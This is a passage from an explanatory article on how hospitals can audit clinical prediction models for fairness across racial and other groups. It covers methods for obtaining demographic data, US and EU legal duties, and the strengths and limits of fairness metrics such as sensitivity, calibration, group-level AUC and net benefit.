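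The obvious explanations did not account for this result. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55, breast density with 0.54 and the patient's diagnoses with 0.61. The researchers also took a model trained only to detect disease, froze it and retrained its last layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86, so the model already contained information about race before the retraining.

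Later work suggests that much of the signal comes from how staff take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reviews studies in which models recognised race from the distribution of grey levels alone, and in which the patient's position for the X-ray contributed a good deal. *RadDiff* (2026) compares chest X-rays of White and Asian patients and also attributes the predictions largely to non-biological factors. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that models using heart scans relied mostly on fat under the skin and image artefacts, and that they remained accurate after the researchers removed the heart from the images.

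A diagnostic model does not necessarily use information about race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* cites work in which diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a model trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that they had learned little or nothing extra about race.

*Hidden Racial Variables*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues for using predicted race in audits because a hospital with no demographic data cannot otherwise tell whether some groups get worse care. The technical objection is that errors in predicted race are unlikely to be random. Very ill patients often have their X-rays taken in bed, in a different position from patients who can stand. If position affects both the predicted race and the accuracy of the diagnosis, a difference in accuracy between positions could appear in the audit as a difference between groups. The predictors also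 cover few groups. Banerjee and colleagues excluded Hispanic patients because hospitals had recorded them inconsistently, and most of their tests on images other than chest X-rays compared only Black and White patients.

There are also ethical objections. Patients who agreed to a scan did not agree to have software guess their race from it. Banerjee and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal construct that depends partly on how people identify themselves, and a guess from pixels overrides that self-identification. The tool could also stay in use after the audit. Stanford HAI's *Risks of AI Race Detection in the Medical System* (2021) warns that algorithms that guess race without clinicians' knowledge may worsen existing disparities. A hospital that can link its images to patients' records or contact the patients has little reason to accept these problems.

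### Asking a sample, or involving a third party

Auditors can collect self-reports by asking patients, and they do not have to ask everyone. The hypothetical hospital from the start has 10,400 patients, of whom 520 had the event, 20 of them in group B. To measure sensitivity, auditors need answers only from those 520, or from relatives of those who have died. A random sample of 520 from all the patients would include, on average, only one group B patient who had the event.

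When patients are asked for their demographic data, reaching them is harder than persuading them to answer. In *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, a survey at an academic medical centre, 117 of 241 potential participants completed the questions. Only one refused, and the other 123 were missed because they or the survey staff were unavailable. If the unavailable patients are sicker than the rest, the sample is biased. Asking everyone can also take years. *Heuristic Algorithms for Assigning Hispanic Ethnicity* cites a large US health plan that had race or ethnicity data for only a third of its members after four years of effort.

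Some patients may be willing to share their demographic data but not want the hospital to hold it. A trusted third party can store the data, match it to the model's results and return only group totals. CDEI's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer*, a report for the UK government, considers such intermediaries promising. *Blind Justice* (2018) notes that hackers could steal the data from the third party, and that a company may have to disclose its model to the third party.

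Encryption can reduce both risks. In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a result together without showing one another their data. *PrivFair* (2022) is a software library that uses this method to audit a model without revealing the model to the holder of the patient data or the data to the model's owner.

Badrinarayanan and colleagues built a version that runs between two teams inside LinkedIn. The auditing team has each member's race probabilities, and the product team has the model's results. Both teams encrypt every member's identifier, each with its own key. The result is the same in either order, so the auditing team can join the two tables without seeing who is in them. It then adds up the encrypted results, weighted by the probabilities, and the product team decrypts only the totals.

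None of this helps with people who don't report their demographic data. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members had reported their race, and Badrinarayanan and colleagues concluded that they could not reliably correct for the differences between those members and the rest. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026), which considers job applicants, adds that organisers must find a third party that people trust and explain the encryption well enough for people to give meaningful consent.

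| Method | What the auditors learn about a patient | Where the cost lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbourhood measure | Which area the patient lives in | Matching addresses to public tables |
| Surname and address | A probability for each group, usually without asking the patient | Matching to public tables and checking against some self-reports |
| Prediction from images | A guess at the patient's race | Labelled images, training and local testing |
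| Asking a sample | The patient's own answer, given knowingly | Staff time, interpreters and repeated attempts at contact |
| Third party with encryption | Group totals only | Contracts, specialist software and recruiting patients |

The first two methods take little work because the tables already exist. A sensible compromise is to use one of them to estimate race for all patients, then ask a modest sample for their race to check how accurate the estimates are at that hospital.

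### Changing the stated group in a case description

Auditors can test a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, without demographic data from real patients. Because the model accepts cases written in ordinary prose, they can make versions of one case that differ only in the patient's stated race or sex and compare the model's advice on each.

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) applied this test to teams of models. The study used 120 cases from real emergency-department records, each written in five versions: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and no stated race. Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first answered alone, then read some of the others' answers over two rounds of debate, and a final step combined their answers into one decision. The main outcome was the triage level, on a five-level scale of urgency. The study tested five models and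 four patterns of communication, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

In 57 of the 60 runs, the Black versions received more urgent triage on average than the White versions. In the other three runs there was no gap. The gap was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level depending on the combination, which is roughly equivalent to moving 2 to 7 patients in every 100 up by one level.

The repeated runs make it unlikely that the direction of the shift is due to the models' random variation. However, all 60 runs used the same 120 cases from a single source, so they are not independent studies, and no hospital was using these teams. Wang and colleagues still regard the shift as a harm because urgent places are limited and care should not depend on a label.

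Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. In an extra experiment, the final triage differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs of runs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those pairs mentioned race. Removing the race words before the final step hardly helped, because the earlier answers already differed. Withholding race from every copy from the start removes the gap only because the two versions are then identical. A team treated this way would therefore pass the test even if it still responds to other clues in real records.

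For 60 of the cases, Wang and colleagues also compared the models' triage levels with those in the hospital's records. Each model was about equally accurate on the Black and White versions. Real groups differ in their illnesses, in how staff describe their symptoms and in how complete their records are. The test deliberately holds these constant by comparing two versions of the same patients. If blood results arrive late for most patients in group B, a model may miss many of their events and still give identical advice whichever group the case description names.

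## What the law requires and permits

A hospital planning an audit faces three legal questions: whether it has to audit, whether the developer must supply the information an audit needs, and whether the auditors may use patients' race or other sensitive attributes.

| | United States (federal law) | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must a hospital compare performance between groups? | No, but it must look for clinical tools that use race, sex, age or similar inputs, and reduce the risk of discrimination | No, but users of high-risk systems will have to monitor them |
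| Must the developer disclose results by group? | Suppliers of certified record systems must report on fairness until 28 December 2026 | Makers of high-risk medical devices must, when appropriate, from August 2028 |
| May auditors use sensitive attributes? | Generally yes, inside the hospital | Yes, if strictly necessary and under six conditions |

### The duty on US hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform law of 2010, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, as nearly all hospitals do. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 that prohibits hospitals from discriminating through their use of "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210). Since May 2025, hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools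 that use any of the six characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

The rule covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, including paper flowcharts and sepsis models. It does not cover administrative software such as scheduling systems, though some of that software also affects patients. In a letter to HHS, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes a model at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could double-book their slots. Marginalised patients were double-booked more often than others. Section 1557's general ban on discrimination still covers such models, but hospitals have no specific duty to look for them.

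The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, not their results. It covers most clinical risk models because most use age. It would not cover a model that used only blood results and vital signs, even if that model missed twice as many events in one group as in another.

The rule does not require hospitals to compute sensitivity by group. HHS said in 2024 that, in judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it might consider the hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. Measuring a tool's performance by group would be good evidence of effort, though a small hospital could probably satisfy the rule with less.

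Section 92.210 is still in force after a court case over the 2024 regulations. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck out only the provisions that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS announced the result in the Federal Register in June 2026 and confirmed that the rest of the regulations remain in force.

### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS's Title VI regulations used to cover disparate impact, where a practice puts one group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. On 23 July 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under those regulations, with immediate effect.

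HHS argues that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, so the regulations went further than the law allowed. It also argues that the regulations gave hospitals a reason to make decisions by race to avoid an investigation. Paula Stannard, director of its civil rights office, said HHS would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

The main objection is that predictive models can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. The California letter, written five months before the change, counts both unjustified treatment and unjustified "impacts" as algorithmic discrimination. Its leading example is the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, which used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. An investigator who has to prove intent would have little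 evidence in such a case. Private lawsuits can't replace government enforcement, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue under Title VI's disparate-impact regulations.

HHS's point about incentives is also open to dispute. Under the old regulations, a disparity alone was not a violation. A hospital could defend the practice that caused it by showing a good reason for the practice, and would then lose only if a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. Still, a hospital worried about an investigation might have preferred to remove the disparity rather than argue about it, as HHS describes.

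The change applies to the Title VI regulations and does not alter the text of section 92.210. But it makes the meaning of "discrimination" by race in that section less clear when a hospital did not intend to discriminate.

After the change, HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. A hospital that measures a large gap for Black patients and keeps using the model without explanation could therefore be creating evidence against itself, and a cautious legal department might prefer not to measure. But a hospital that never measures will find it harder to show that it made the reasonable efforts section 92.210 requires. Correcting a gap needs more legal care than measuring it, because setting a separate threshold for each race would change some patients' treatment, while comparing the model's sensitivity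 by race does not.

### What developers had to disclose

A hospital usually has to ask the vendor which of its tools use race or age as an input. From January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 gave hospitals some help. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic record systems, and more than 96% of hospitals rely on certified systems to provide care, according to HHS (2023). Earlier certification rules required disclosure of little more than a decision tool's developer, funding, date and published source (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). HTI-1 required suppliers that offered a predictive tool as part of a certified system to give users 31 "source attributes", together often called a model card.

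| Subject | Number of attributes | Those that bear on fairness between groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, funding and output | 4 | None |
| Intended use, patients and users | 4 | None |
| Uses to avoid and known risks | 2 | None |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | Which demographic variables the model uses; how well the training data represent different groups |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair; how it managed bias |
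| Outside validation | 4 | Where anyone tested the model for validity and fairness; how well those data represent different groups |
| Measured performance | 5 | Fairness in the developer's test data; fairness in outside data |
| Monitoring | 4 | How, and how often, fairness is checked; fairness in local data |
| Updates | 2 | How the developer corrects problems with validity or fairness |

Eleven of the 31 items concern fairness, and a complete card would have given auditors a baseline. For example, if a developer had reported a sensitivity of 80% in both groups of its test patients, a hospital that found 70% in one group would know that something had changed between testing and clinical use.

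In practice a card could contain much less information. ONC did not prescribe a measure of fairness, so two suppliers could report figures that could not be compared. A supplier could also mark some attributes as unavailable, including fairness in outside data and fairness in local data, the two most useful to a hospital. HTI-1 separately required suppliers to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

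### The removal of the model card

In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping both requirements, and it did so in its final rule, HTI-5. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress, ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026 and most of it takes effect on 28 December. The rule drops the model card requirement as proposed but is milder in other respects. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that ONC removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the planned 34.

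The California letter, sent in February 2026 to oppose the proposal, sets out ONC's four reasons:

- Most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to use the cards, and ONC knew of no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one.
- The savings and other benefits that ONC had expected from transparency had not appeared.
- Other technology companies working in health care did not have to provide cards, so oversight was inconsistent.
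- Removing the burden would encourage innovation.

With the final rule, ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). HHS expects the whole rule, not the cards alone, to save $1.55 billion, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The EHR Association (2026), the trade body for record vendors, welcomed HTI-5 in general terms.

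A large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some commenters accepted that clinicians rarely read the cards but said the main readers were the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor software. ONC has only weak evidence on whether these staff use the cards, because it made its proposal less than a year after the cards became compulsory, and a hospital committee that consults a card when choosing a product has no reason to publish that it did so.

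California's evidence comes from an inquiry its attorney general opened in August 2022 into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals replied that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and that they could see little of how it worked. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents called transparency important.

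None of this proves that the cards worked. The inquiry began more than two years before suppliers had to provide them, so it is better evidence that hospitals lacked information than that the cards supplied it. The survey covered members of an organisation that promotes transparency, and respondents who call something important may not use it. California responds that ONC should have improved the cards instead of abolishing them.

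ONC's case is weakest where it relies on other regulators. Many decision tools built into record systems fall outside the FDA's review, as Nonalgorithmic points out, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule. That rule binds hospitals, not vendors, and hospitals can follow it only if they know what goes into a model. They will now have to ask for this information in the purchase contract, and again with each update. Large health systems can insist on such terms, but independent hospitals, which already check far fewer of their models for bias, may find it harder.

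### Models that count as medical devices

The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that detects strokes on brain scans. In January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, it recommended that makers report performance separately for groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. It also encouraged them to plan how they would monitor the device in use, and gave an example of a model card for the public summary. Such guidance is not binding, and a draft carries even less weight.

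Older public summaries contain little information about the patients in the tests. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined 692 devices that the FDA had cleared or approved between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the patients' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not give their ages. Performance by race must be rarer still, since reporting it requires recording each patient's race. The FDA may have seen data that the summaries leave out, but a hospital choosing a device has not.

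### Using sensitive data in the United States

An American hospital that already has data on its patients' race or language can generally use it for an audit. The federal health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, let hospitals use their own records to assess and improve the quality of care without asking each patient. Outside researchers usually need the patients' authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or data stripped of direct identifiers.

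### Article 4a of the EU's AI Act

Under European law, organisations may not process "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and health. Age and sex are not special categories, but even an audit by age uses outcomes such as sepsis or death in hospital, and records of patients' illnesses are health data.

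The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service, from deployers, who use one. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a hospital that buys a sepsis model is a deployer, and one that builds a model and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. The original Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias covered only providers of high-risk systems, so a hospital that wanted to audit a purchased model by ethnicity needed another legal basis.

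The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, widens the exception and places it in a new Article 4a. The exception now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the preamble, harmful bias can come from deployers' actions as well as from the system they bought. This applies to hospitals, which often choose the threshold and decide who responds to a flag.

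Article 4a permits such processing but does not order anyone to audit. The processing must be exceptional and strictly necessary, a limit that the EU's data protection authorities had asked legislators to keep, according to the National Law Review. The preamble carries over the safeguards of the old exception, in Article 10(5), under which an organisation must meet all of these conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
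2. Technical limits prevent reuse of the sensitive data, and up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes, protect them.
3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of their retention period if that comes first.
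6. Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have served.

The evidence on proxies is relevant to the first condition, because a hospital could cite the errors that come from estimating ethnicity by neighbourhood as a reason for using patients' own answers. Read strictly, the fourth condition stops a hospital from sending ethnicity data to outside auditors, such as a university or a trusted third party, although encrypted methods that release only group totals may fit it better. The fifth condition complicates repeat audits if the hospital collected the data only for the audit.

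### When the EU's other duties begin

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to examine their training and test data for bias. Their instructions for use will have to state, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. Deployers will have to monitor the system according to those instructions. These rules come closer to a disclosure duty than anything left in US certification, but they don't require a hospital to compute its own results by group.

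Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments delayed the start of these rules. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices that need an outside assessment, the rules now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than before. For some uses that the Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients, they start on 2 December 2027.

Device makers may eventually have fewer duties than the Act now imposes. A new provision, Article 2(13), allows the European Commission to limit certain requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection. The provision covers the articles on examining data for bias and on instructions for use. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit, and for which systems.

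## Choosing the performance measures to compare

US and EU law let the hospital choose the measure, and that choice can determine whether a model looks fair. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) reports 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies. An audit needs only a few, and the right ones depend on what staff do with the model's output.

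### Four measures and the decisions they suit

The figures given so far for the hypothetical hospital leave out false alarms. With invented numbers for those, the table looks like this.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the event, flagged | 400 of 500 | 14 of 20 |
| Patients without the event, flagged | 950 of 9,500 | 57 of 380 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 70% |
| False positive rate (1 − specificity) | 10% | 15% |
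| Positive predictive value | 30% | 20% |

The equalized odds difference is the larger of the gaps in the two error rates:

max(|sensitivity_A − sensitivity_B|, |FPR_A − FPR_B|),

where FPR is the false positive rate. Here the gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the difference is 10 points. Error rates matter most when a missed case does the damage, as with a sepsis patient who waits longer for antibiotics because no alert fired. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, uses the share of events missed instead of the share caught, so that the quantity compared is the harm itself.

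The combined figure loses information, since it would still be 10 points if group B had no excess false alarms. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of models that predict death in hospital, keeps the two rates separate for this reason.

A doctor who tells a family that their mother has a 20% risk of dying needs calibration. The threshold is irrelevant to that conversation, but the number has to be right for patients like her. A model is calibrated in group g if

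Pr(event | score = p, group = g) = p, for every score p.

A rough check compares the total number of predicted events with the number that occurred. If the scores of the 400 patients in group B add up to 16 but 20 events occurred, the model understated the group's risk. The totals can match even when the model overstates low risks and understates high ones, so Matos and colleagues want a calibration plot for each group, showing the observed event rate at each level of predicted risk. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) explains that summaries which average the size of the errors and ignore their direction tend to be too high in small groups.

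When a care programme has fewer places than candidates and takes the highest scores first, the ranking matters more than the exact risks. The AUC within group g is

AUC_g = Pr(R_i > R_j | i had the event, j did not, both in g),

where R is the score. This covers only half of the problem, because candidates for a scarce place also compete with patients from other groups.

Net benefit helps with the decision whether to act on the flags at all. It subtracts the false alarms from the events caught, at an exchange rate set by the threshold t:

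NB = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and N the number of patients. A hospital that acts at a risk of 10% accepts nine needless checks for each event caught, so each false alarm offsets one ninth of a correct flag. At that threshold, the hypothetical hospital's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.095/9 = 0.029 in group A and 0.035 − 0.1425/9 = 0.019 in group B.

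*Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) recommends comparing a model with the better of two defaults, treating everyone or treating no one. Here, flagging no one scores 0 and flagging everyone scores −0.056 in both groups. The model beats both defaults in both groups, but group B gains about a third less from it.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. Its performance is equal in both groups by the standard of equalized odds.

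| | 10% have the event | 5% have the event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the event | 100 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms | 90 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 47% | 40/135 = 30% |

A nurse who answers an alert finds a real case about half the time in the first group and less than a third of the time in the second. The formula shows why. With π for the share of patients who have the event,

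PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

If sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in both groups but prevalence differs, the positive predictive values must also differ, except in the trivial cases of a model that produces no false positives or detects no cases. Raising the second group's positive predictive value to 47% at the same sensitivity would require cutting its false positive rate from 10% to 4.7%, making the error rates unequal.

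Calibration runs into the same trouble. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, cite Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) for the incompatibility of many fairness criteria. The best-known version concerns a model that is calibrated in both groups, gives patients with the event the same average score in both (call it m₁), and gives patients without the event the same average score in both (m₀). In a calibrated group the average score equals the event rate, so

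π = π × m₁ + (1 − π) × m₀, which rearranges to π/(1 − π) = m₀/(1 − m₁).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their event rates must also be equal. The argument fails only if prediction is perfect, with m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0. A model can therefore have all three properties only if the groups have equal event rates or the model makes no mistakes.

This result concerns exact equality, and the unavoidable gaps can be small when event rates are close. It also cannot justify gaps between groups with the same event rate. In the hypothetical hospital, 5% of patients in each group have the event, so none of the gaps in the first table is mathematically necessary.

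### Ranking one group against another

Suppose a model gives group A patients a score of 30% if they go on to have the event and 15% if they do not. In group B the scores are 14% and 7%. Within each group, every patient who has the event scores higher than every patient who does not, so the AUC is a perfect 1 in both. But a programme that enrols patients with the highest scores first will take everyone in group A, including those who would have stayed well, before anyone in group B.

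Pairing patients across groups exposes the fault. The cross-group AUC is the chance that a patient with the event in one group outranks a patient without it in the other. It is 1 for group A's events against group B's healthy patients, and 0 the other way round. If the groups are the same size and have the same event rate, each of the four kinds of pair makes up a quarter of the total, and the overall AUC is 0.75. So the overall AUC is not an average of the group AUCs, and it can be lower than every one of them. (Sensitivity behaves more simply: the overall figure is the average of the group figures, weighted by their numbers of events.)

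Cross-group figures multiply quickly. Three groups give nine values and ten groups give a hundred. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, propose one value per group instead, which they call the group-level AUC. For group m it is

gAUC(m) = Pr(R_i > R_j | i had the event, j did not, at least one of them in m).

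They defined a matching version of the concordance index, which measures how often the patient who has the event sooner had the higher score. They then tested both on one of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular risk, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, the kind caused by fatty build-up in the arteries. They used the records of 166,088 Americans, of whom 2,934 developed that disease.

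| | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance | AUC within group | Group-level AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Hispanic | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

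Wang and colleagues conclude that the new measures reveal differences that within-group figures miss. The table supports that much, because within-group AUC hardly varies by race or ethnicity while the group-level values differ considerably.

The two new measures give opposite results about which groups are worse off, even with the same model and patients. PREVENT ranks Asian and Hispanic patients unusually well and publicly insured patients badly on group-level concordance, but the reverse is true on group-level AUC. One possible reason is that concordance uses only pairs in which the second patient was observed for longer than the first took to have the event, so groups with different lengths of follow-up contribute different mixes of pairs. Wang and colleagues leave the statistical properties of both measures to later work.

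A second limitation is that the definition counts a pair spanning two groups for both of them, whichever patient had the event. In the invented example above, the group-level AUC is 0.67 for both groups, though group B bears all of the harm. An auditor who finds a low value still needs the cross-group figures to learn which group the model ranks too low. For now, the new measures are best used as a quick screen.

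### Net benefit when groups start from different risks

Net benefit has its own problem in comparisons between groups. Flagging no one scores 0 everywhere, even though it leaves 100 patients in every 1,000 untreated in one group and 50 in another. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, trace this to the standard derivation, which drops a term for the event rate because it is the same for every model. It isn't the same for every group, so they put it back:

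sNB = 1 − π + λ × NB.

Here λ is the effect of treatment, from 0 if treatment does nothing to 1 if it fully prevents the harm. A group scores 1 if nobody in it suffers the event, and 0 if everybody suffers it and nobody is treated.

We can reuse the two groups from the incompatibility example, with a threshold of 10% and a treatment that prevents half of the harm (λ = 0.5).

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the event | 5% have the event | Difference |
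| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary net benefit of the model | 70 | 29 | 41 |
| Subgroup net benefit, nobody flagged | 900 | 950 | 50 |
| Subgroup net benefit, with the model | 935 | 965 | 30 |

The model favours the first group according to the first row. The other two rows show that this group starts out and remains worse off, but the model narrows the difference.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to a model that predicts type 2 diabetes within five years. The model was built on the records of 477,558 people in the UK Biobank research database. People with a predicted risk of 15% or more would join a lifestyle programme, and the researchers took λ = 0.58 from a trial of such a programme. Scores are per 10,000 people.

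| | Nobody in the programme | Model that includes ethnicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

Every group gained, and the gap between White and Asian people shrank by 48 points, from 421 to 373. A version of the model without ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian people, and they gained 32 points less. Enrolling a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25 points, but only by making both groups worse off. Nobody joined a programme because of the model, so these benefits are calculated on the assumption that the programme works equally well in every group.

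Unlike AUC, net benefit for the whole population is the mean of the group values, weighted by group size. Improving one group's net benefit therefore raises the population's, without reducing any other group's if there are enough places for everyone selected. When places are short, someone has to choose how to divide them between groups. In a second model, for lung cancer screening, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues capped scans at 3% of people and varied the thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else. Across the best available combinations, population net benefit varied by only 0.8 points per 10,000 people, while net benefit for the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2, so favouring that group reduced the population's net benefit very little in this case.

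### The opioid model at Stanford and the Veterans Health Administration

*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) shows how AUC and net benefit can lead to different judgments of the same model. The model, from Stanford, predicts prolonged opioid use, meaning a new prescription 90 to 180 days after surgery. The researchers ran it on past records of 397,150 patients of the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), then retrained it on VHA data. Prolonged use was much more common among the VHA patients (34.3%) than among those at Stanford (14.7%).

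| | Stanford | VHA, original model | VHA, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Thresholds at which the model beat the defaults | 10–50% | 20–60% | 10–80% |

The original model's AUC was fairly similar across the VHA subgroups, averaging 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.01. It was 0.68 for Hispanic patients and 0.70 for other patients, a difference that is statistically clear in so large a sample but small in practice.

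The exception was patients who had received opioids in the year before surgery. The model's AUC was 0.63 for them, compared with 0.68 for other patients, and it underestimated their risk whenever it predicted less than 60%. Naderalvojoud and colleagues report that the model became useful for this group only at a threshold of about 50%, compared with about 20% for patients in general. A clinic using a 30% threshold would have done just as well by treating everyone in the group as high-risk.

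They count this shift as a disparity that retraining failed to remove, but part of it comes from the group's event rate. Flagging everyone has a net benefit of zero exactly when the threshold equals the event rate. In this group that threshold was about 50% both before and after retraining, so about half of these patients must have gone on to prolonged use, which retraining cannot change. The model's underestimates of risk are better evidence that it is faulty.

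The area under the precision-recall curve would have misled an auditor. It rose from an average of 0.37 at Stanford to 0.53 at the VHA, as one would expect when the event becomes more common, while AUC fell.

### Error rates against calibration and benefit

Matos and colleagues rated the metrics they found, and their verdict on the most popular one is harsh.

| Comparison between groups | Rating | Main reason |
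| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC within each group | Recommended, alongside calibration | Covers ranking only |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended where the clinical rationale is clear | Reflects the quality of decisions, but needs more testing |
| Calibration summaries | Use with caution | Need a plot for each group |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate, reported together | Use with caution | Depend on a threshold that is often arbitrary |
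| Equalized odds | Inadvisable | Unclear how to combine the two rates |
| Cross-group AUC | Inadvisable for now | Too little validation |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Inadvisable | Favours groups with more events |

Only 19 of the 63 metrics came from work on health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measured clinical usefulness. The ratings are based on expert judgement, not simulations or patient data. They are consistent with *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide to 32 measures that recommends AUC, calibration plots, net benefit and plots of the predicted risks. Two people worked on both the review and the guide, so the guide is not independent support for the ratings.

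The best argument for comparing error rates is that a model can be calibrated for a group and still be useless to it. A model that gave all 400 patients in group B a score of 5%, their event rate, would be perfectly calibrated for that group. At a threshold of 10%, it would flag none of them and miss all 20 events. Its sensitivity of zero would show this failure, and auditors can compute sensitivity without deciding how many false alarms detecting one event is worth.

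The usual objection, levelling down, is a sound criticism of equality as a target for redesigning a model, but a much weaker argument against measuring the gap. The hypothetical hospital could close its 10-point gap in sensitivity by ignoring 50 of the 400 correct flags in group A, which would hurt 50 patients and help nobody. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues make this criticism of equalised odds. An auditor who finds a gap, however, can recommend better care for group B.

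A more serious problem with equal error rates is that they may require a different threshold in each group, so that two patients with the same risk get different treatment. With calibrated scores and one threshold, equal risk leads to equal action, although sensitivity can then differ between groups for reasons other than a flaw in the model (see the section on what a performance gap shows). Net benefit also identifies the useless model, which scores 0 in group B. But someone has to choose the threshold and, for the subgroup version, the effect of treatment. A positive net benefit also doesn't establish that a model is fair. Matos and colleagues think it may still be a problem if every group benefits but one benefits less, and they would set a minimum acceptable performance for all groups instead of aiming for equality.

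For a model already in use, most of this is reason to report several measures and decide which matters most based on the decision the model informs. The hospital already uses a specific threshold, so the objection that thresholds are arbitrary is much weaker. For a sepsis alert, the audit should put sensitivity and the false positive rate first, as separate figures, and include net benefit to show whether the alert is worth having in each group. *KAISEN* gives another reason to avoid a single score. In its tests on synthetic data, the method that improved calibration most did not reliably reduce gaps in error rates, and a combined score would have hidden that.

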